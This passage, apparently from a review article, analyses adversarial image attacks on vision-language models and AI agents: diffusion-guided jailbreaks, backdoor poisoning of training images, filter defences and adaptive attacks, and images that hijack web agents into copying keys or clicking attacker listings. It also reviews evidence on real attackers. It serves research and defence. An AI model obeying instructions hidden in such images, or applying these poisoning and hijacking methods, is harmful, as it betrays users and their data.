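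The similarity score only loosely predicted how often an attack succeeded. An earlier attack, Chain-of-Attack, scored 0.749 on the model InstructBLIP and succeeded in 68.7% of cases, while IPGA scored 0.751 on MiniGPT-4 and succeeded in 87.2%. On LLaVA, the attack with the higher score sometimes had the lower success rate (0.667 and 37.6%, against 0.658 and 40.2%). The score is still useful for ranking attacks on the same model when their scores are far apart, but it can't show that one attack is slightly better than another, or that an attack "works" on a model.

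Success rates are not directly comparable between papers either. AdvDiffVLM succeeded on LLaVA 91.2% of the time and IPGA only 51.9%, even though Cao and colleagues used LLaVA's own visual encoder as a stand-in when testing IPGA. (They call their tests black-box, but an attacker who has part of the victim's model has grey-box access.) These figures don't show which attack is stronger, because the tests differed. AdvDiffVLM only had to make LLaVA mention the main object, while IPGA had to achieve what GPT-4 judged a complete success. The two teams also used different sizes of LLaVA, and Cao and colleagues limited changes to each pixel value to 8 of 255 steps.

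The measured success may also be of little use to an attacker, because anyone who can see the picture will notice the mistake if a model describes a bird as a skateboarder. Cao and colleagues ran a second experiment with a more realistic goal: changing the answer to one question about a picture, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, while leaving the answers to other questions alone. They used 1,065 cases in which every victim model had answered both a target question and an unrelated one correctly before the attack. The version of IPGA built for this task produced the chosen wrong answer on BLIP-2 in 83.3% of cases, while the model still answered 85.2% of the unrelated questions correctly. On LLaVA-NeXT, a much larger model, the figures were 52.4% and 83.4%. A diffusion-guided attack could aim at the same goal, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

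### Stealth measured by formula

The claim that AdvDiffVLM's pictures look better than those of other attacks rests on four formulas and some sample images. No human raters took part. The formulas measure different things:

- SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of the altered picture with those of the original, and gives 1 for identical pictures.
- LPIPS compares the internal responses of a neural network to the two pictures, and gives 0 for identical ones.
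- FID compares the statistics of a whole set of altered pictures with those of a set of ordinary ones. Lower is better.
- BRISQUE looks only at the altered picture and estimates how distorted it is by noise, blur and similar faults. Lower is again better.

AdvDiffVLM scored best on SSIM, LPIPS and FID. Guo and colleagues call these results significantly better, but the margins over the next best attack are small: 0.699 against 0.693 on SSIM, 0.293 against 0.299 on LPIPS, and 107 against 111 on FID. On BRISQUE, AdvDiffVLM scored 33, well ahead of the pixel attacks (56 to 70) but behind AdvDiffuser (15). These results fit the idea that diffusion-based pictures have less visible noise than those made by pixel attacks, but they give no strong reason to think that the pictures are closer to the original.

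The same paper also gives a small example of the trade-off between effect and stealth. The full version of AdvDiffVLM feeds its output back in several times, which makes the attack transfer better but lowers image quality, as expected from the toy example of stronger guidance. After a single pass, the pictures scored 0.719 on SSIM, 0.236 on LPIPS, 96 on FID and 17 on BRISQUE. The final pictures scored worse on all four measures, with about double the BRISQUE score. These results contradict Guo and colleagues' claim in their introduction that the repetition further improves visual quality.

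None of the four formulas measures whether a person would notice the changes to an image. The SCOOTER study asked people, and found that all three of the diffusion attacks it tested left visible changes. It did not test AdvDiffVLM, so that attack's stealth remains untested on human viewers. Stealth may matter much less when the target is something like a shopping agent that no one is watching.

### The picture across fifty papers

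Alotaibi and Ahmed selected fifty papers from 154 candidates. Ten describe attacks that don't use diffusion and are included only for comparison. Of the other forty, eighteen cover attacks on classifiers and related systems, ten concern vision-language models, and twelve deal with text models or defences. They call their work a narrative review, and the first author did most of the screening, so small differences between the counts shouldn't carry much weight.

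The survey's most useful finding is that the attacks on vision-language models depend little on what is special about diffusion. Of the ten papers, two describe methods that work through the denoising process itself. Six use an image generator just to draw a scene, a character for role-play, or a target for another attack to imitate. Of the remaining two, one describes a generator of adversarial noise that is not strictly a diffusion model, and the other attacks the image generator itself.

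Most of the papers whose attacks only generate pictures study jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests its safety training should make it refuse. IDEATOR, in which one model proposes pictures and a generator draws them, gives the clearest comparison between open and closed models. Among open models, it succeeded on 94% of attempts against MiniGPT-4, 88% against InstructBLIP, 82% against LLaVA and 75% against Chameleon. Among closed models, it succeeded on 46% against GPT-4o and 20% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the closed models were roughly two to four times harder to jailbreak, and they treat the lower success rate on closed models as the main limit of this group of attacks.

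AdvDiffVLM, which has a different goal, also had mostly lower success rates on commercial systems than on open ones. But HADES, which also uses a generator to draw its scenes, succeeded 90% of the time on LLaVA and still 72% of the time on Gemini Pro Vision, an early closed model from Google. Success in half of all attempts on GPT-4o is also a high rate for an attacker who can try several times. IDEATOR needed only about five queries on average to succeed on MiniGPT-4.

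GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, are the newest closed models for which the survey gives success rates for image attacks. It therefore doesn't show whether a diffusion-guided picture would work against a commercial model released in 2025 or 2026. Newer models may resist the attack better, or their visual parts may still share CLIP's weaknesses. *Grounding-Driven Attack*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, got results on GPT-5.4, so image attacks in general have not stopped working on newer products.

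Comparisons with simpler methods are also missing. Alotaibi and Ahmed judge that the strongest attacks built purely for jailbreaking change pixel values directly and don't use diffusion. One of them reached 96% on MiniGPT-4, slightly above IDEATOR, though it had white-box access. AdvDiffVLM was compared with eleven other attacks, but none of them simply writes words into the picture, which would need neither gradients nor stand-ins. Cao and colleagues' comparison included one attack that uses a generated picture as its target, but none that steers the denoising. Without such comparisons, it's hard to say how much a paper on diffusion guidance adds to what an attacker could already do.

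In the survey, nine of the ten papers on vision-language models released their code, compared with nine of the eighteen on classifiers and related systems. Publishing an attack in this field has therefore usually meant releasing a working tool along with the idea.

### Poisoned training images

An attacker can also target a model before it is trained, by planting altered pictures in its training data. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) used diffusion guidance for this in *CBV*. They assume an attacker who publishes a dataset, knows nothing about the model others will train on it, and cannot influence the training. The attacker wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger, here a faint pattern laid over the picture. In the main experiments, the model is meant to describe people as dogs when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise.

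Earlier backdoor attacks on vision-language models changed both the captions and the pictures, so comparing the two could expose them. CBV leaves the captions correct and alters only the pictures. It uses CLIP as a stand-in for the target model to give the pictures some of the hidden features of one that carries the trigger. With 5% of the training pictures altered, the backdoor worked in 84% to 88% of captioning tests on four open models with about 7 billion parameters. Five older attacks that also left the captions alone, all designed for simpler vision systems, never exceeded 15%. Most attacks that changed captions did slightly better than CBV, at around 90%. With only 2% of the pictures altered, CBV still worked in about 60% of tests on LLaVA.

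Guo, Qin and colleagues report almost no loss of normal performance, which is truer of Qwen-2.5-VL than of LLaVA. On ordinary questions about pictures, Qwen-2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.4%, and LLaVA's from 78.2% to 74.9%. Of two existing defences, one detected only about 30% of the backdoors, and the other began to damage the model before it had removed the backdoor. The evidence that nobody would spot the altered pictures is again limited to examples and formulas, with no human raters.

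This result is serious for anyone who trains on data from strangers, but it is uncertain how far it applies to deployed products. A developer must adopt the poisoned dataset, and it must make up a large enough share of the training data. The attacker must then get the finished model to process a picture containing the trigger. Guo, Qin and colleagues did not test whether the attack works when poisoned pictures are a tiny part of a very large collection.

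CBV also shows how published methods spread among researchers. It takes its derivation of the guidance term from the AdvDiffVLM paper, including the minus sign that should be a plus. The update rule that CBV states before the derivation has the correct sign. In about two years, researchers went from using the technique to attack finished models to using it to attack training data.

### Diffusion as a filter

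The ability of diffusion models to generate natural pictures also makes them useful for defence. DiffPure, introduced in 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to an incoming picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The large shapes survive the noise, and the model fills in the fine detail with what natural pictures usually contain. An adversarial pattern is not typical of natural pictures, so much of it disappears along with the noise. The filter sits in front of the classifier or vision-language model, which doesn't need retraining.

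In terms of the guided score, DiffPure pushes a picture back towards high $p(x)$, so it should work best against attacks that ignore $p(x)$ and less well against attacks that already account for it. Guo and colleagues' results on the five open models are consistent with this. After cleaning by DiffPure, the success rate of SIA-CWA fell to between 1.5% and 5.8%, while that of AdvDiffVLM was still between 10.2% and 22.4%.

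Guo and colleagues present this as breaking the defence. AdvDiffVLM did survive the filter better than any other attack in the test, but the filter still removed between 76% and 85% of its successes, so a company using DiffPure would have been much safer than one without it. They don't report how well the models described ordinary photographs that had been through the filter. A company would also need to know this, because a filter that blurs small print or faces may not be acceptable in a product.

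AdvDiffVLM was not designed to defeat DiffPure, so the test was an easy one for the filter. A better test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and optimises against it and the model together. For DiffPure, the attacker follows the gradient from the classifier's output back through every denoising step to the original picture, much as attacks on latent codes do. This takes a great deal of memory because there are so many steps.

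Alotaibi and Ahmed describe how Kang and colleagues dealt with the memory problem by processing the chain in segments. (Their method, also called DiffAttack, is unrelated to the earlier attack of that name.) With white-box access to both the filter and the classifier, the new attack lowered the measured robustness of filtered classifiers, by 10% on ImageNet according to the survey. Later adaptive attacks confirmed that diffusion filters are weaker than they seem against an attacker who takes them into account. DiffPure still offers some protection against such an attacker, and probably more against one who doesn't know a filter is in place.

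Adaptive tests of this kind have so far focused on image classifiers. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed CoDefend, a diffusion-style filter for models that take both pictures and text, and reported large gains in robustness, including against attacks not seen in training. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published test of CoDefend against an attacker who knows how it works. Because DiffPure proved less robust than reported under adaptive attacks, CoDefend's reported robustness is best read as an upper estimate.

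## Experiments on agents that browse the web and operate computers

When a chatbot describes a bird as a skateboarder, the user can look at the picture and disregard the answer, but an agent's answer goes to software that carries it out. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to install tmux, a command-line tool, and along the way visited a web page containing an image optimised to mislead it. The agent opened a terminal, copied a file into a folder set up for the attacker, and went back to the installation, so a user who checked only the installation would have seen nothing wrong.

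A misread picture has to pass through several pieces of software before it does this kind of damage, and the attack can fail in any of them.

### From screenshot to action

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, divide the work of a web agent into four stages:

1. The agent's software takes a screenshot and lists the things on the page that the agent can act on, giving each one a label.
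2. The vision-language model receives the screenshot, the list and the user's task, and writes a reply. It might recommend clicking item 21 and explain why.
3. A parser extracts the command from the reply and discards the explanation.
4. The browser looks up which element has the label 21 and clicks it. The page changes, and the cycle starts again.

Some agents have no list of labels and work with screen positions or typed commands instead. Liu and colleagues write the general process as

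$$y_t = M(I_t, b, h_t), \qquad a_t = P(y_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

The model $M$ turns the screenshot $I_t$, the user's task $b$ and the history $h_t$ into a reply $y_t$. The parser $P$ turns the reply into an action $a_t$, which changes the computer's state from $E_t$ to $E_{t+1}$. An outsider who supplies a picture controls only part of $I_t$.

The browser may shrink or crop the attacker's image, and the model may ignore it. The model may also output the action the attacker wanted in a format the parser rejects, or choose a label that now belongs to a different element on the page. Even a correctly executed click may only lead to a login screen. An agent's success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows at which stage the researchers measured it.

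### An advertisement that changes the next click

MIRAGE, introduced earlier, uses diffusion models to attack web agents. Dai and colleagues assume that the website is honest and the attacker is one of its advertisers or merchants. The attacker can replace the picture in one region of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screenshot, but can't change the site's code, its buttons or the agent's instructions. Dai and colleagues also assume that the attacker has white-box access, on the grounds that many people run agents on open models to save money.

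The attack starts from an ordinary picture and combines diffusion guidance with a pattern of small pixel changes. It confines these changes to the darkest parts of the picture, where people are less likely to notice them.

The tests used 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a public collection of web tasks with stored screenshots from 137 real sites. In one task, the user wants to add *The Wire* to a watchlist, and the attacker wants the agent to click a button in an advertisement instead. Dai and colleagues tested SeeAct, a research agent, with four open models, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with one of those models. SeeAct describes its next action in words, then uses the page's code to turn the description into a command.

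The experiments compared MIRAGE with five other attacks. Of the five, the strongest on SeeAct was WebInject, which adds a pixel pattern to the entire screenshot. Two others write the attacker's instruction in plain words inside the same region that MIRAGE uses. The remaining two, which imitate a pop-up or add instructions to the page, never made SeeAct issue the right command in more than 10% of tasks.

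| Agent and model | MIRAGE, description | MIRAGE, command | WebInject, command | Better of the two plain-text attacks, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% | 75.4% | 6.0% |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 70.2% | 18.4% | 8.6% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 4.3% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL | 97.1% | 95.6% | 41.7% | 27.0% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL | single stage | 98.5% | 25.8% | 44.2% |

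MIRAGE's lead is large, but the WebInject figures call for some caution. WebInject's original code was unavailable, so Dai and colleagues rebuilt the attack without the part that adapts it to different monitors.

MIRAGE's success rates were measured under favourable conditions. Because the tests used stored pages, they scored the agent's command but couldn't show whether a purchase would have gone through. The published algorithm also takes the user's task and the exact screenshot as inputs. A real advertiser knows neither in advance, and would need one picture that works for many visitors with different requests. Dai and colleagues report, without giving figures, that success drops when the agent uses another screen resolution. They expect training on several resolutions to fix this.

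Dai and colleagues use attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each part of its input contributes to the next word, to explain how a tenth of the screen can outweigh the rest. The model gives every image token a score, takes the exponential of each score, and divides by the total, so the resulting weights add up to one. If a patch supplies 100 of 1,000 image tokens and all scores are equal, it gets 10% of the weight. Raising the score of each patch token by 4 multiplies its exponential by about 55, which gives the patch 86% of the weight and leaves 14% for the rest of the page. This arithmetic shows that a small patch could dominate, but it doesn't show that MIRAGE works this way. The paper's direct evidence is a map of one model's attention on one page, which Dai and colleagues offer only as an illustration.

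### How much is lost between the reply and the deed

Liu and colleagues measured what happens after the model replies. They defined 15 harmful goals, such as copying the user's private login key, deleting a folder of course notes or stopping a VPN service. They combined each goal with two web pages and four harmless user tasks, then ran the 120 combinations on five open models, for 600 cases in total. For each model, they trained a patch of 700 by 500 pixels using white-box access to that model. The patch consists of ordinary pixel changes made without diffusion.

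They report three rates:

- The target-string rate, 84.5%, is the share of cases in which the model's reply contains the attacker's command in full.
- The parsing rate, 47.0%, is the share in which the agent's parser recognises the reply as the attacker's action.
- The end-to-end rate, 20.3%, is the share in which the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for instance with the key copied or the service stopped.

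| Model | Reply contains command | Parser accepts action | Computer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |

A model can output the attacker's command without carrying it out, as UI-TARS shows most clearly. It produced the command every time, but in the live test it clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions, and the attack never succeeded. Aguvis often wrapped the command in explanations or broke it into fragments that its parser couldn't use. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. The two Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's task. Even when the parser accepted the action, the attack could fail because the wrong window was active or the steps came in the wrong order. Qwen3.5-4B alone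 accounted for 67 of the 122 end-to-end successes, so the average success rate of 20.3% depends heavily on which models the study included.

Some of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% probably occurs when the browser renders the patch, before the model replies, and the rest occurs at the parser. Liu and colleagues call all 600 cases online, but elsewhere they describe the target-string rate as an offline measure, taken before they put the patch on a web page. The parsing rate comes from the live test, in which the browser renders the page and may crop or compress the patch. The paper doesn't report the two losses separately.

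The experiment's design made the attack easier because all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal and write something there. An agent that was only reading a page would have had to depart further from its task, and the end-to-end rate might have been lower.

Han and colleagues found a much smaller loss. Their attack, WebMirage (unrelated to MIRAGE), alters a product photo or profile picture to make the agent pick the attacker's listing over its competitors. They counted a success only when the browser executed the click. They used only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different listing and finished the job when shown the original picture, so every success is a changed decision. Over 2,250 tasks and four agent configurations, the average success rate was 91.9%. In the tests with SeeAct, 90.0% of attacks produced the click and 86.9% went on to the resulting purchase,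 booking or choice of provider. When an agent made the click but didn't finish, the usual reason was a login request, a pop-up or a page that failed to load.

What the attacker asks for explains part of the difference. Choosing listing C has the same form as choosing listing A, so the parser accepts it and later steps proceed as they would for any purchase. A command to copy a private key, however, is unrelated to the user's task.

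Han and colleagues also optimised the picture for the agent's parser. They traced the agent's code to find which words of the reply reach the browser, and trained only on those. This shortened the target from 88 tokens to about 10 on average and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. Chameleon, the best earlier attack they tested, reached only 17.4%. The comparison favours WebMirage, because they had to adapt Chameleon from another goal and gave it a fixed target label. Even without the parser analysis, though, their method worked well on most tasks.

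### Pages that change

An advertiser rarely controls where a picture appears. Liu and colleagues tested whether an attack still works elsewhere on the page by moving one patch around. The reply contained the attacker's command in 11 of 12 cases at the position used in training, but in none of 96 cases across eight nearby positions. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of agents that shop from screenshots, also assumes that the attacker knows the page layout. It acknowledges that this is a benchmark condition and that a merchant who merely uploads a picture would not have this knowledge.

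WebMirage shows that the dependence on position isn't inevitable. Han and colleagues trained each picture on many rearranged versions of a page, which amounts to solving

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(I(\delta,k,z),\,q_k,\,y_k\big)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the attacker's picture, $k$ is the slot in which it appears, and $z$ is the set of competing pictures around it. $I$ is the resulting screenshot, and $q_k$ is the rest of the model's input, including the list of labels. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model is likely to give the reply $y_k$, which names the label the attacker's listing has in that arrangement. The same $\delta$ has to work on average over all arrangements.

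The attack largely kept working on arrangements that the training had not covered. Success fell by about 2 to 5 percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by about 5 to 8 for a site offering home services. Rewording the user's request lowered the success rate from 94.1% to 89.8%. The size of the picture mattered more. In a separate test with four listings, the average success rate was 97.4% when the attacker's picture covered 10% of the screenshot and 62.8% when it covered 2%.

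Han and colleagues also tried to stop the attack. JPEG compression, which many sites already apply to uploaded pictures, reduced its success rate to 75.2%. Strong random noise reduced it to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of its normal tasks. Three existing defences for web agents hardly helped, leaving the rate between 86.5% and 91.9%. One of them checks whether a proposed action is risky, and clicking on a product is not. Replacing the short labels with random codes cut the attack's success rate to 11.7% on shopping tasks, but the agent's accuracy on unattacked pages fell from 100% to 15.9%. The agent was harder to hijack because it could barely use its own labels. Liu and colleagues suggest requiring extra confirmation before terminal commands and system changes. This should work better against their attack than against WebMirage's, but they didn't test it.

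### What the results imply for products in use

None of the three studies placed an attack picture on someone else's live site. MIRAGE's tests used stored screenshots. Liu and colleagues put their patches on GitHub Pages sites they had built and on a local copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Han and colleagues came closest to real conditions. Their agents visited 13 public sites, including Amazon, Walmart and Airbnb, while the researchers' own browser swapped one picture for the altered version, so no other visitor saw the change. They also ran 540 of their tasks on a sandbox copy of a shop. No one has tested whether an advertising network or marketplace would accept these pictures, or how its processing would affect them.

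The agents that failed so often all ran on open models whose internals the attacker could inspect. These conditions can also arise outside the laboratory, because OpenClaw is public software and anyone can connect an open model to it. The results give users who do that reason for concern. The attacker does not need to know the exact version of the model. Pictures that Han and colleagues made for one model worked on closely related models in 81% to 94% of cases, but on models from other families in only 4.5% to 23.8%.

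These experiments provide little evidence about agents built on closed commercial models. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues attacked any. Dai and colleagues ran SeeAct on GPT-5.4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, using patches made for LLaVA, and the agent produced the attacker's command in 8.4% and 13.2% of tasks, respectively. An instruction written in plain words did about as well, with the better of two versions reaching 13.5% on GPT-5.4 and 12.3% on Gemini. The results therefore don't show that a diffusion-made advertisement is a greater threat to these models than plain text. Rates near 10% could still matter to an attacker whose advertisement reaches thousands of agents, but that attacker could use text instead.

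Closed models can be made to misread pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with ordinary pixel changes developed on public versions of CLIP. In hundreds of attempts to make the models mistake a person's identity or miss sexual content, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) reports success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made its pictures with the help of an open model, without querying the commercial ones. Both sets of figures cover only models' answers about pictures, and no browser carried out a command in these tests.

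Zhang and colleagues explain why such attacks can transfer between models while MIRAGE's mostly doesn't. Making a model misidentify what a picture shows exploits features that many models share in how they process images. Getting it to follow an instruction hidden in a picture depends on how that particular model responds to the picture's content, so this transfers unreliably. The most exposed commercial agents are therefore probably those whose actions depend directly on what a picture shows. If a shopping agent has to choose the most luxurious of three watches, an attacker only needs to make it misidentify one of them, and its normal reasoning will then lead it to the wrong choice. Zhang and colleagues show a commercial assistant recommending the wrong watch in this way. The assistant didn't buy the watch, but for an agent authorised to buy, the remaining steps are routine.

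### What diffusion adds

In the only direct comparison in these agent studies, Dai and colleagues removed the diffusion part of MIRAGE and kept the pixel changes. On SeeAct with LLaVA, the success rate for the agent's description of its next action fell from 95.7% to 73.6%. With 163 tasks, a difference of 22 points is far too large to be chance. Diffusion also slowed the attack slightly, from an average of 53 minutes per picture to 60.

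The reason diffusion helped is less clear. Dai and colleagues think it lets the search cover more possibilities. They also say that adding denoising steps raises success because the pixel pattern gets more rounds of optimisation, so some of the benefit may come from the extra rounds. They didn't test diffusion guidance without pixel changes, and they ran the comparison on only one model.

Diffusion is usually chosen because its pictures look natural, but the comparison shows no such benefit here. On LPIPS, the measure of visible difference described earlier, MIRAGE scored 0.068 with diffusion and 0.060 without it, where lower is better. A second measure, of how much neighbouring pixels differ, was nearly the same for both. Restricting the pixel changes to dark areas did help. Without this restriction, LPIPS rose to 0.106, while the success rate was slightly higher, at 97.4%. Dai and colleagues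 acknowledge that the patch can still be conspicuous on a plain, light-coloured page.

They also asked 30 people to compare screenshots in pairs and pick the one that looked malicious. The participants picked MIRAGE's in 22 of 300 comparisons (the paper's text gives 8, but its table adds up to 22). This is good evidence that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than the other attacks, most of which put obvious text or pop-ups on the page. But the participants never compared it with an untouched page or with the version without diffusion, so the survey doesn't show that people would miss it or that diffusion helps hide it.

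WebMirage reached similar success rates with ordinary pixel changes and white-box access, so diffusion is not necessary for hijacking an agent that runs on an open model. Its task was easier in that the agent only had to choose one suitable listing over another, but harder in that the image had to work for requests not used in its training and the browser had to execute the click.

Comparing the three agent attacks with much cruder pictures would be more informative about the danger of publishing them. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a shopping agent running on GPT-5 chooses between packs of Diet Pepsi after someone has added fake bestseller badges to one product photo. Anyone can make such a badge in an ordinary image editor, without a diffusion model or access to the agent's internals. None of the three attacks was compared with a picture of this kind, so it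 is still unknown how much a merchant would gain by learning the more sophisticated methods.

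## What attackers are observed to do

Researchers have found pictures that criminals altered to get past AI systems. Most of the alterations are crude, such as a blurred logo or a misspelt company name. Laboratory attacks on classifiers usually use a model's gradients to compute the picture, but researchers who looked for criminals doing the same have not yet confirmed a case.

### Incident databases and surveys

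The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched it for "evasion" and got 2 results, then for "adversarial machine learning" and got 6. The consultancy Gartner had predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, poisoned training data or stolen models by 2022. Nothing in the database suggests a problem on that scale, although a keyword search can miss relevant reports because a news story about a fooled camera may contain neither phrase.

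A more deliberate search, reported in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), also found little. It combined earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because someone had neglected ordinary security practice. Published accounts often left out important facts about the company and its AI system, which made the attackers' goals hard to determine.

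Surveys can uncover incidents that never became public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI-based system or workflow, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of the five cases involved poisoned training, one involved job seekers gaming a recruitment system, and two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the people reporting them doubted were deliberate. The other 19 respondents gave too little detail to classify, or described data breaches and ordinary security problems such as hijacked computing power.

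The survey contains no clear case of a deliberate attack with a picture, but its sample was not random. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and fewer than a third claimed any knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Someone who has never heard of adversarial examples will probably attribute a strange misclassification to a bad model.

An attack appears in a database only if the victim notices that something went wrong, recognises it as an attack and reports it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning -- Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that their security engineers mostly couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine learning systems. When Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) proposed a common format for AI security incidents, they knew of no earlier proposal for collecting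 them, although reporting of AI safety incidents was about to become a legal requirement.

If, to use invented figures, firms noticed one attack in ten, recognised one in ten of those they noticed, and reported one in ten of those they recognised, a thousand attacks would produce one report. An almost empty database is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare. It is better evidence against frequent, expensive attacks, because a firm that loses a lot of money usually finds out, even if it doesn't know how the thief took it.

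### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for attacks directly, in the records of a security company whose product detects phishing pages (imitations of real websites made to steal passwords). The product uses several image classifiers to examine a page's logo, overall appearance and login form. A phisher therefore has to mislead classifiers whose internals are secret, which is close to the black-box problem that researchers study.

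The product scores each page and passes the ones it is unsure about to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages. The study focused on imitations of the 40 most frequently targeted sites, and the product was unsure about 9,174 of these. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of the uncertain pages for possible adversarial examples. They stopped at 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages, and then tried to work out what had confused the detector in each.

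| Tactic | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name restyled | 25 |
| Logo blurred | 23 |
| Picture cropped | 20 |
| Company name missing | 16 |
| Logo missing | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Logo stretched | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| "Log in" wording disguised | 6 |
| Parts masked | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. Blurring, cropping and stretching make it harder for software to read the text in a picture, and phishers have used them for decades. None of the tactics requires knowledge of machine learning.

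The study shows that real attackers manipulate pictures to mislead image classifiers, and that crude methods at least partly succeed. It is less informative about sophisticated methods, because Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that the maker of any particular page used gradients. Only the maker could say for certain. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reuses the hundred pages to study how people perceive them, and repeats this caution.

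The way the pages were selected is a more serious problem. The analysts' queue contained only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A well-made adversarial example would be classified as harmless with high confidence, so it would never have entered the queue. The researchers inspected the pages by eye, so they might also have missed changes too small to see. Even if the hundred pages were a random sample and none involved gradients, the true share could still be as high as about 3%.

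Later papers have cited this study more often than they have repeated it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intruders, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade detection. The citation repeats the earlier finding and is not based on a new search for such attackers.

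### Why crude methods may suit attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues describe two more cases that help explain their findings. One is Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, with models such as nudity detectors. Researchers usually attack this kind of model, but a spammer who can fool it still has to get past the other three layers.

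The layers also make an attack harder to develop. Many black-box methods learn from a long series of queries, which the first layer is designed to block. Attackers who are blocked typically can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. In the laboratory, a model usually answers every query immediately and never bans the researcher.

The other case is a 2021 competition in which contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same on screen but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had used. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries. They had planned to build copies of the detectors and attack those, but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries.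 Instead they relied on their knowledge of how web pages work.

The rules rewarded this choice, so the competition doesn't show what a criminal with unlimited queries would do. But it shows that the number of queries, a common measure of effort in research papers, can be misleading. The winners spent 42 days, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days. A criminal who doesn't have to ration queries would probably prefer the faster approach.

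### Supposedly real attacks, examined again

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, which includes case studies described as real. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society), Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined these cases together with some well-known papers that claim to describe practical attacks. Eight cases remained after they excluded those without independent documentation and those in which people had misled a system by hand, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages.

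For each case, they asked whether an attacker could have reached the same goal more easily, whether the attack would have served a real attacker's purpose, and whether ordinary security measures would have prevented it. They also recorded whether the attack had happened only in an academic setting, whether researchers had tested a live system without malice, and whether outsiders had found a flaw and reported it to the company.

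By this account, three of the eight cases were attacks that researchers carried out in academic settings. In three more, outsiders reported a weakness to the system's owner. Another was Google's evidence that Microsoft's search engine Bing was copying Google's results, which involved no attack on a machine learning model. Only the last, a tax fraud in China, was a crime from which the attackers are known to have gained.

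In one academic case, a specially computed sticker, printed and worn on the front of a hat, can prevent a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. Raff and colleagues point out that the attack was much less effective on other models, and that cropping out the sticker would defeat it. The sticker is also conspicuous, so it could draw attention to someone who wants to go unnoticed.

Raff and colleagues excluded attacks carried out by hand, so their selection should favour technically sophisticated ones. This makes it more informative that they found only one crime. But eight cases are too few to estimate how often any kind of attack happens. Most of the cases also predate June 2023, when a version of the paper appeared, so they can't show what attackers have done since.

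The paper takes the danger more seriously than its title suggests. Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical against an average company, since an attacker with that much access probably has easier options, but they consider evasion with black-box or grey-box access realistic. They also recommend hardened models for products that users can take apart, citing an antivirus program that outsiders learned to evade by studying the copy sold to customers. The same reasoning applies to agents that run on open models.

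### Synthetic faces and identity checks

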